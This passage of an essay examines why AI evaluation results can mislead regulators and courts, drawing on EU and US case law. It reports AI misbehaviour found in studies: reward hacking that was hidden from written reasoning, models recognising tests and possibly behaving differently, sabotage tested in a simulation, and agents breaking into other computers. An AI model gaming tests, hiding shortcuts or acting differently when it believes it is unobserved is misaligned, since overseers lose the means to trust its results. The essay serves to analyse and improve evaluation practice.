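|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 27% | 21% |
| 5 | 41% | 29% |
| 10 | 65% | 39% |
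| 20 | 88% | 47% |

Each test would need a false-pass rate of about 1% to keep the overall chance of a false pass at 10% over ten attempts. A regulator can make that correction only if it knows the number of attempts.

Honest companies also retest their systems. Article 9 describes risk management as iterative, so a company that finds a fault, repairs it and tests again is doing what the law requires. It can avoid overestimating how well its system works by reusing one set of CVs freely during development and saving another for a single final test.

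Reusing the same CVs causes a different problem, because the model may learn the right answers for those CVs without getting better at reading others. A developer can cause this by accident if it trains a model on internet text that includes benchmark questions.

A developer can also choose or adjust the test. In the earlier engineering example, the software scored 0.80 on one fairness metric and 1.00 on another, so the company could report only the second. Reiter (2025) describes a real case in which an outside researcher ran SWE-bench Verified on OpenAI's o1 model and got much lower scores than OpenAI had published. OpenAI had changed the benchmark in a way that Reiter thinks was perhaps justifiable, but that made comparisons with other systems meaningless.

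### Private tests on a public leaderboard

The best-documented case of selective reporting comes from Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of chatbots. Visitors enter a question and vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers, and the site turns the votes into scores. Singh and colleagues examined two million of these comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025.

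"The Leaderboard Illusion" found that some providers had privately tested many versions of a model on Chatbot Arena and published only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions in a single month before it released Llama 4. The highest of many scores is probably a lucky one, so this practice raises the published score even if all the versions are equally good. The paper's simulation suggested that the gain could be 100 points or more. A 100-point lead would normally mean that a model wins about 64% of its comparisons with the lower-scoring model.

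The site's operator, Arena, replied that the spread of scores in the study's simulation was arbitrary. In Arena's own analysis, the gain was about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, enough to win about 52% of comparisons, and it shrank to zero as new votes came in. Arena also denied favouring large companies, saying that a policy published in March 2024 let any provider test as many versions as the site had room for. Several of the study's researchers disclosed that they worked for Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard.

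The two estimates differ mainly because they are based on different spreads in scores. If 50 equally good versions each have a standard error of 5 points, the highest score will be about 11 points too high on average. To gain 100 points from the best of ten, the scores would need a standard deviation of about 65 points. With thousands of votes, luck wouldn't produce a spread that wide, so most of the gain would come from choosing versions that voters prefer. Arena sees this selection as helping providers find their best models. In a safety test, though, the highest-scoring version isn't necessarily the safest.

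Arena's defence also depends on people continuing to vote after a model is released, whereas a company that has passed a pre-launch test has no reason to take it again.

Singh and colleagues also found that increasing the share of the site's data in a model's training from zero to 70% raised its win rate on a related benchmark, ArenaHard, from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena objected that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 questions scored by an LLM judge, so the result doesn't show what would happen on the live site. That is a fair defence of the site, but it makes the result more relevant to compliance, because many automated evaluations are also fixed sets scored by an LLM judge.

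### A penalty that hid the shortcuts

Training can produce a misleading improvement even if nobody intends it. Training rewards a model for results that score well, and models sometimes find shortcuts, such as code that passes the tests without solving the problem. Researchers call this reward hacking. Developers look for it partly by reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not used for any product, in which a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. According to results quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while solution features associated with shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from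 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without the penalty on reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop in mentions.

A dashboard that counted these mentions would have shown a 61% improvement. The penalty was meant to reduce the shortcuts themselves, which seem to have become more common. If the features of the solutions reliably indicate shortcuts, silent shortcuts became about four times as frequent (1.26 × 36.4 ÷ 11.2). *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives this as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

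The CV company could make a similar mistake with its rejection letters. Suppose an LLM judge scores each letter's explanation on whether it refers to a requirement in the job advertisement, and the company trains the model to score well. The explanations will probably cite the advertisement more often, but the software may still reject people for the same bad reasons.

*A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that OpenAI's and Anthropic's latest models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. This is encouraging if the evaluators looked for cheating in the work itself. If they relied on the models' written reasoning, the count could have fallen for the same reason as in Google's run.

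### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to detect that it is being tested. It could make results misleading even if the developer is honest.

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to tell 413 transcripts of tests from 333 transcripts of real use. Their score is the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would give 0.50. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than its predecessors. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) examined the internal activity of 15 open models and found that evaluation awareness also rises with model size.

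OpenAI's own tests were even easier to recognise. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.2 classified transcripts of its own work. It labelled as tests at least 98.9% of the transcripts from each kind of test, but only 5.38% of real ChatGPT conversations. OpenAI's private tests were about as recognisable as public ones.

A model that can recognise a test when asked may not consider the possibility otherwise. The UK AI Security Institute therefore counted how often models raised it unprompted while doing simulated research jobs at an AI company. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 26.5% of cases without written reasoning and 36.3% with it. For a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, the figures were 12.7% and 17.1%. These are minimum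 figures because, as the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) warns, a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. Even when told that the situation was real, models in *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) indicated that they were in a test 15% to 55% of the time.

Researchers know much less about how far recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) describes an experiment on a model deliberately trained to behave differently in tests. When researchers altered the internal activity linked to recognising tests, the model behaved more as it would in real use. But according to the paper, such alterations can also directly affect a model's willingness to refuse requests. A change in behaviour therefore doesn't prove that awareness caused it.

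Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse than it is. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) found that models were more likely to comply with the requests in a safety test when they believed it was testing their capabilities. Li and colleagues add that a model might behave badly because it thinks that nothing in a simulation has real consequences. They list as an open problem whether models that recognize a test act on that knowledge without prompting.

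A worst case with hypothetical behaviour shows why evaluators still worry about models recognising tests. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of the cases it takes to be real and never when it suspects a test. If it recognises 99% of tests and mistakes 5.38% of real uses for tests, it will misbehave in 0.01% of tests and about 0.95% of real uses. Evaluators running 3,000 tests would then have a 74% chance of finding no misbehaviour. If they found none, they would use the rule of three to put the failure rate at no more than 0.1%, but the rate in real use would be more than nine times that.

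The CV company has an easier job than a frontier model developer, because it can test its software on real CVs. But if it shows the model two CVs side by side that differ only in the name, the model may well recognise a test for bias.

### Making a pass harder to game

If an authority keeps the test CVs secret and regularly replaces them, the company can't train its model on them. Software can write new CVs, although a person should check that they resemble real ones. The company can still make repeated attempts, and ten different secret tests give the non-compliant software a 65% chance of passing at least once. Models can also adapt to a test whose questions keep changing. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) notes that they can overfit to the formats and topics popular on Chatbot Arena, even though its users keep writing new questions. Applicants can't check a test they can't see, so the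 authority should at least publish the metric, the threshold and how it chose the CVs.

Repeated attempts are easier to control if somebody records them all. Article 9 requires the company to fix its metrics and thresholds in advance, but not to register them or report failed runs. Singh and colleagues recommend that Chatbot Arena permanently publish every score and limit how many versions a provider can test at once, for example to three. Software can easily log each run, with the time, the result and a digital fingerprint of the model. The log will miss any tests the company runs on other computers, so an authority would have more reason to trust the final result if it ran that test itself.

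Williams and colleagues registered forecasts in advance and used more realistic tests. They took real ChatGPT conversations, removed the last reply and had a new model write one. LLM judges counted instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The team froze its forecasts for GPT-5.4 before looking at the results from real use. Across several releases, when the rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method correctly predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. The simulated conversations were also much harder to recognise as tests than OpenAI's usual evaluations.

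Because the team had registered its hypotheses, readers can see that one failed. Overall, the forecasts were no better than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue. One misbehaviour, in which the model used a web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something, was 21 times as common as forecast. Rare failures are also easy to miss, since one that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million.

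The CV company could use this method by running last month's applications through a new version of its software before release, if its customers and data protection law allow it. The company could automate most of this, but people would have to decide what counts as a mistake and check that the judge detects it.

An outside evaluator can take the choice of test away from the developer. Souly and colleagues built a realistic simulation for testing models. On ordinary coding tasks, even the best model could tell it from real use only 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But the models could still recognise as simulated the scenarios that mattered most, which gave them a chance to sabotage safety research. Human judgement was essential here too, because an LLM judge flagged some runs as sabotage and every one in the sample that people reviewed was a false alarm. Souly and colleagues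 found no sabotage, but they warn that a model might attempt it only when it is confident it won't be caught.

Monitoring in real use avoids the problem of models recognising tests, at least if the model can't tell when it is being monitored. Software can calculate the shortlisting ratio every week, though a person will usually have to find out why it has fallen. But the company can still aim for whatever the authority monitors. If the authority looks only at the ratio of women to men, the company has little incentive to look for unfairness towards older applicants.

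Complaints and incident reports are harder to game through training, because they come from people who believe the software has harmed them. Automated tools can group them and might flag that a dozen came from people who used the same dictation program, but a person still has to investigate. A lack of complaints is weak evidence of safety, since rejected applicants rarely learn how the software ranked them. It would also be a bad target, because the company could meet it by making complaints harder to submit.

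## What courts and regulators accept as proof

A rejected applicant whose complaint is not resolved may take the company to court, where a judge will have to decide how much weight to give the company's test results. No court has had to do this under Article 9, which doesn't apply to recruitment software until December 2027. But courts have dealt with similar problems elsewhere, and the closest case arose from the hacking of a tax agency.

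### What "appropriate" meant for a hacked tax agency

In July 2019, Bulgarian media revealed that hackers had broken into the national tax agency's computers and that personal data from them were online. The breach affected over six million people, and several hundred of them sued. One woman asked for 1,000 leva (about €510) because she feared someone might misuse her data, blackmail her or even kidnap her.

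The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, requires organisations to protect personal data with "appropriate" technical and organisational measures. The agency produced documents intended to show that it had done so. A Bulgarian court dismissed the woman's claim, partly because she hadn't proved that the agency had failed to act. On appeal, Bulgaria's Supreme Administrative Court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union how to judge such a case. The Court of Justice answered in December 2023, in case C-340/21. Its judgment was the first specifically about the GDPR's security requirements, according to *A Closer Look at the GDPR's Security Requirements* (2024).

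The Court held that a successful attack doesn't by itself prove that the security measures were inappropriate. In its view, the GDPR "establishes a risk management system" and doesn't claim to eliminate risk, so the agency must be allowed to defend its measures. If judges read Article 9 the same way, one unfair rejection wouldn't automatically put the CV company in breach. A serious failure could still be strong evidence against the company, but it would have a chance to respond.

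National courts must judge the measures in two stages. They first identify the risks in the particular case, including their likelihood and severity. They then ask whether the measures suit those risks, considering the state of the art, the cost, and the nature and purposes of the data processing. The organisation has some discretion, but the court must be able to evaluate its reasoning. The court must also look beyond how the organisation planned to comply and examine what the measures were, how the organisation applied them, and their "practical effects" on security.

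This last point supports the use of automated evaluations, because a good test is direct evidence of practical effects. A company with many written policies and no results would be in a weak position. But the Bulgarian court also asked whether an expert's report was a "necessary and sufficient" means of proof, and the Court of Justice ruled that it couldn't systematically be either. Such a report may be unnecessary if, for example, an independent authority has recently reviewed the measures. The review must be recent because the organisation has to keep its measures up to date.

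A judge also may not infer "exclusively or automatically" from an expert's report that the measures were appropriate. The right to an effective remedy in court requires an impartial tribunal to make its own objective assessment. That reasoning should apply at least as strongly to a dashboard, because a judge can ask an expert why a ratio of 0.90 seemed good enough, while the only reasons behind a pass on a dashboard are those of whoever set the threshold. The judge may still find the test persuasive, provided someone explains what it measured and why the result should count.

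### Who loses when the evidence is unclear

The Court of Justice also held that the organisation must prove that its measures were appropriate, even when someone sues it for damages. The GDPR requires organisations to be able to demonstrate compliance. The Court added that the right to compensation would lose much of its effectiveness if the people whose data had leaked bore the burden of proof.

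The burden of proof can decide a case when a test is inconclusive. In the earlier example with 500 women and 500 men, the measured ratio was exactly 0.80, with a 95% interval from about 0.65 to 0.98. Suppose a court treats 0.80 as the lowest acceptable ratio. The test doesn't show whether the true ratio is probably lower, as the applicant claims, or probably higher, as the company claims. If both sides rely on this test, whoever bears the burden of proof loses.

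The burden of proof also affects how much testing a company has reason to do. If the company must prove that its software is acceptable, a larger test may help it do so, but if the applicant must prove that the software is unacceptable, the company may be better off with a small, vague test or none at all.

Under the AI Act, the provider bears much of the burden of showing regulators that it complies. If a national authority makes a reasoned request, Article 16 requires the provider of a high-risk system to demonstrate that the system meets the Act's requirements. Article 55 places a similar duty on developers of the most capable models if they don't follow a code of practice or a harmonised standard.

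The Act helps the rejected applicant less. It gives her no right to compensation, so she would have to sue under another law, most obviously EU law on sex discrimination at work. Under that law, once she establishes facts that suggest discrimination, the employer must prove that there was none. A poor shortlisting ratio could be one of those facts, and the company's own test would then be evidence against its customer, the employer.

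The tax agency also couldn't escape liability just because criminals had carried out the attack. It had to prove that it was in no way responsible for the event that caused the damage. The CV company might face a similar argument if an applicant's hidden text pushed better candidates off a shortlist. It would struggle to blame only the applicant if it had known about the trick and done nothing.

The GDPR case is a limited guide to Article 9. The GDPR lists the cost of security measures as a factor to consider, whereas Article 9 refers to what is "technically feasible". The Court also derived the burden of proof from the GDPR's wording, so another court could reach a different result under a law with different wording. The Court's refusal to let an expert's report decide the case is easier to apply to Article 9, because it rests on the general right to an effective remedy.

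### Cars that were clean in the laboratory

A CV-screening company can pass a test because the test CVs don't resemble real ones. Carmakers deliberately passed tests in a similar way, and the EU's judges had to decide what those results proved.

The EU limits how much nitrogen oxide, a harmful pollutant, a car may emit. When the diesel cars in case C-693/18 were approved, each new model had to pass a laboratory test that simulated a fixed pattern of town driving four times and then a trip out of town. The cars had a valve that reduced nitrogen oxide emissions by sending part of the exhaust gas back into the engine. Their software detected the test conditions and opened the valve wider. In normal driving, the software partly shut off this flow of gas, and emissions rose.

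The Court's press release, which appears in Debrecen Sun's *A manufacturer cannot install a defeat device*, describes an expert's findings in the French investigation. If the valve had worked on the road as it did in the laboratory, the cars would have emitted significantly less nitrogen oxide, but their engines would have clogged faster and needed more frequent and expensive maintenance.

EU law prohibits "defeat devices", parts of a car's design that weaken emission controls in normal use in response to conditions they detect, such as temperature or speed. The EU Court of Justice ruled in December 2020 that software which detects the approval test is a defeat device. Its *Order of the Court (Seventh Chamber) of 6 May 2021* (2021) repeated the ruling in three parallel cases and makes clear that such software is prohibited even if it occasionally cleans the exhaust properly on the road.

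*GSMB Invest* (2022), case C-128/20 at the Court of Justice of the European Union, was harder because the software didn't detect the test. An Austrian company bought a Volkswagen van in 2011, and Volkswagen updated the van's software in 2017. After the update, the emissions control system worked fully only when the outside temperature was between 15 and 33 °C and the van was below 1,000 metres. Outside those conditions it gradually switched off, and emissions rose above the legal limits.

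The dealer made several arguments that an AI developer might also make. It pointed out that every maker of diesel vehicles in the same emissions class used such a temperature window, and that Germany's approval authority had accepted it. It also argued, in essence, that "normal use" meant the conditions of the approval test. Finally, it disputed the temperatures, saying the system worked fully down to 10 °C outside, slightly below the German annual average of 10.4 °C.

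The regulation didn't define "normal use", so the Court of Justice looked at the term's wording, its context and the law's purpose. It took normal use to mean driving on real roads in the EU, which the laboratory test did not reproduce. Elsewhere, the regulation required manufacturers to limit emissions effectively throughout a vehicle's normal life, and nothing in it allowed them to treat the test differently from the road. The law was meant to protect the environment by considerably reducing nitrogen oxide emissions, and a vehicle that met the limits only in the laboratory would undermine that purpose. Temperatures below 15 °C are normal in the EU, so the temperature window was a defeat device.

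The regulation allows a defeat device that a vehicle needs to protect its engine and operate safely. The dealer and the German government tried to use this exception, but the Court read it strictly. A device that switched off the emission controls for most of the year could not qualify, because the exception would then apply more often than the rule.

The Court also rejected the arguments that the device was justified because it was state-of-the-art technology or because alternatives cost more. The legislators had already considered manufacturers' economic interests when they set the limits. A manufacturer could rely on the exception only if no other technical solution would prevent an immediate danger. The Court left the Austrian court to decide whether that was true of this van.

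### From exhaust gas to CVs

The Court used the law's purpose to interpret an undefined phrase, and Article 9 contains many undefined phrases. Article 9 covers both the intended use of the CV software and its reasonably foreseeable misuse, so a court could easily conclude that a test must reflect real applicants. The software scored 0.95 on the test CVs and 0.87 on real applicants' CVs, and such a court would start from 0.87. The company also couldn't safely rely on evidence that its competitors used the same test.

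For a breach of Article 9, it wouldn't matter whether the company had cheated, because the article is about the risk that remains. That risk is the same whether the company chose the test CVs cynically or carelessly. A defeat device, by contrast, has to detect conditions "for the purpose of" changing how the emission controls work, and a test set of CVs with too few career breaks doesn't do that.

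Like the car software, a language model that recognises tests may behave differently during them, but its developer may never have intended this. Under the emissions rules, lawyers could argue about whether behaviour that a model picked up in training is an "element of design". Article 9 avoids that argument because the company has to deal with the risk wherever it came from.

The analogy is weaker for the final judgement. Emissions law had numerical limits, so once the Court had decided that real driving counted, the vehicle's emissions on the road were plainly too high. A judge can rely on the AI Act's purpose to look at real applicants, but not to decide whether 0.87 is acceptable. That purpose is also more mixed, since Article 1 mentions both a high level of protection and support for innovation.

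Official approval gave the carmakers limited protection. In 2022 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that approved environmental associations must be able to challenge a vehicle's approval in court (*Approved environmental associations must be able to bring legal proceedings*, 2022). Buyers who suffer damage from an illegal device can also claim compensation from the manufacturer. Agence Europe's *Court of Justice of European Union interprets right to compensation* reports a later ruling that approval doesn't necessarily mean the authority agreed that the device was lawful. The CV company would have even less protection because it assesses its own product.

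### Meeting an official standard in an American court

American courts usually treat compliance with a regulation as evidence, but not conclusive evidence, that a company took reasonable care, because regulations normally set a minimum. The California Supreme Court discussed this rule and an important exception in *Ramirez v. Plough* (1993).

A mother who could read only Spanish gave her baby aspirin, and the baby developed Reye's syndrome, a rare but very serious illness associated with aspirin. The packaging carried a warning in English but not in Spanish. The court accepted that circumstances may require a company to do more than regulations demand. But a court can treat the regulatory minimum as enough when a case involves only the ordinary situation the regulation was meant for. Federal rules required the warning in English and left other languages optional, so the court found the manufacturer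 not liable for omitting a Spanish one.

For an approved AI test, this suggests asking whether the authority considered the hazard in dispute when it set the standard. A company that met an official minimum ratio for women and men would have a good defence against a claim that the ratio should have been higher, but a much weaker one against the applicants with dyslexia in the earlier example, because the authority had never considered their dictation program.

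Legislators can give compliance more legal weight. Federal law sometimes blocks claims under state law altogether, as the US Supreme Court held in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) for certain medical devices that had passed a rigorous federal review. Texas presumes that a manufacturer is not liable if its product met a mandatory federal safety standard covering the risk that caused the harm. The injured person can rebut this presumption by showing that the standard was inadequate or that the manufacturer withheld relevant information from the government. O'Keefe and Frazier's proposed rebuttable presumption for approved compliance tools would work similarly.

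All these exceptions depend on a standard that a public authority has set. If the company picks its own pass mark, a passing result shows that it ran a test and met its own target. A jury could treat this as evidence of care, or conclude that a careful company would have set a higher target.

### New York's ratio without a pass mark

New York City regulates products almost exactly like the CV company's. Since July 2023, Local Law 144 has barred employers from using certain automated hiring tools unless the tool has had a "bias audit" within the past year and the employer has published a summary. The law sets the metric, which is each group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group, calculated by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of these.

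The city's law sets no minimum for this ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.60 and still comply, though it may be liable under other laws. Federal agencies have long used the four-fifths rule, under which they generally regard a ratio below 0.80 as evidence of a discriminatory effect, but the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission calls it "merely a rule of thumb".

Some journalists nevertheless reported that companies would have to prove that their software "isn't sexist or racist", according to *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025). The researchers spent hundreds of hours looking for published audits and found 116, in 44 reports. These covered only about 2% of the 500 largest US companies, although nearly all of those companies use software to track applicants.

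The published ratios looked good. An earlier study that they cite had collected 13 reports, in which 96% of 386 ratios were above 0.80. But Gerchick and colleagues found that many tools could be violating the four-fifths rule once they allowed for applicants whose sex or race was missing from the data. An invented example shows how this can happen:

| | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Ratio |
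|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants who gave their sex | 255 of 1,000 (25.5%) | 300 of 1,000 (30%) | 0.85 |
| Applicants who didn't | 45 of 300 (15%) | 60 of 200 (30%) | 0.50 |
| Everyone | 300 of 1,300 (23.1%) | 360 of 1,200 (30%) | 0.77 |

The auditor sees only the first row and reports 0.85. Every number in the report is correct, but the software's ratio for all applicants is below four-fifths.

The metric itself can also mislead. If a tool scores people instead of selecting them directly, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. This describes an employer that interviews half of its applicants, and few employers do. In the earlier example, women scored 2 points lower than men on average. With equal numbers of women and men, about 46% of women and 54% of men would score above the median, a ratio of 0.85. At the bank that interviews one applicant in twenty,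 the ratio would be 0.65.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called New York City's enforcement of the law "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The criticisms included poor handling of complaints and inaccurate compliance reviews. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the comptroller's auditors found 17 potential violations among 32 companies, where the city had found few. The city has promised to adopt most of the comptroller's recommendations.

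City officials mainly had to check whether employers had commissioned an audit, published it and notified applicants, which is much easier than deciding whether a risk is acceptable. But employers have wide latitude to decide whether the law covers their tools, so a missing audit doesn't prove a violation. The EU may have a similar problem if companies argue that their products aren't high-risk.

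New York's experience is the best available evidence that requiring a common metric is not enough. The metric makes employers easier to compare, but someone still has to set a minimum, check the data and look for employers that published nothing.

The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms to reduce the risks they create for society through "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures, and to pay for an independent audit every year. The Act doesn't set a metric for these terms. The auditor gives an opinion that is positive, positive with comments, or negative. If the auditor can't examine something or reach an opinion on it, the audit report must explain why.

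That last rule could also be useful in AI evaluations. The CV company's dashboard shows only passes and failures, so a test with 50 women over 55 is reported in the same way as one with 20,000. Adding a third result, "not enough evidence", would be more honest. But an auditor's opinion on whether measures are reasonable is still the judgement of one professional, whom the platform chooses and pays. The Court's reasoning about expert reports suggests that a judge shouldn't simply adopt that opinion.

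### What the Commission has done since August

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict access to them, and fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). In September, a Commission spokesman said it could also demand measures to reduce risks and, in extreme cases, withdraw or recall a model (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

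The power to evaluate matters most here because it lets the Commission check a developer's test results with its own tests. Article 92 of the Act allows this when the information a developer has supplied isn't enough to assess compliance, or when the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk. The Commission can appoint independent experts and demand access to the model, including its source code. The unit responsible for evaluations had 36 staff just before the powers took effect, according to Stan's (2026) *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. With so few people, it will have to choose which results to check.

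The enforcement steps reported so far are requests for information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* describes the first formal requests, which the AI Office sent on 24 August. Developers of models with systemic risk had to answer additional questions about their duties under Article 55. The office also opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and businesses that build on the models, and appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing. According to *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (TIC's en la Web, 2026), more than 30 providers received requests, and misleading answers could lead to fines.

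The office has also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their AI agents broke into other organisations' computers. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) called these cases the first enforcement test of the rules. The requests cover security, external evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises the Euronews report. The office had already found that documents both companies disclosed voluntarily were insufficient.

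In its first prominent cases, the office has asked about outside evaluation and monitoring in real use, as well as security. Similarly, in the Bulgarian case, the Court required a judge to examine how the organisation applied its measures and what effect they had, not only its plans. But a request for information is only the start of an investigation, and it doesn't show which answers the office will accept.

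The office may not have the power to act on these incidents. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute how far the Act reaches in such cases, and *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) describes similar doubts among legal experts. One difficulty is that the Act generally excludes research and testing before a model goes on the market, but this exclusion doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions. The office's power may therefore depend largely on how a court classifies a test that was meant to be a simulation but reached real computers.

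A developer has to explain how it complies when the AI Office asks, but if the Commission decides to fine the developer, the Commission will probably have to prove the breach, as authorities normally must when they punish a company. The Court of Justice can review the fine in full and cancel, reduce or increase it. The Commission's own tests would then be open to the same questions as a developer's, such as whether they resembled real use and how many times they were run.

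Draft procedural rules would make it important to keep good records. The Commission normally has five years to impose a fine, but any of six investigative steps would restart that period, up to a limit of ten years (Rijo, 2026, *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*). A developer might therefore have to defend a 2026 test in 2036, which would be difficult if it had kept the score but not the model, the test questions or the failed runs. Companies would see the Commission's file only through outside advisers.
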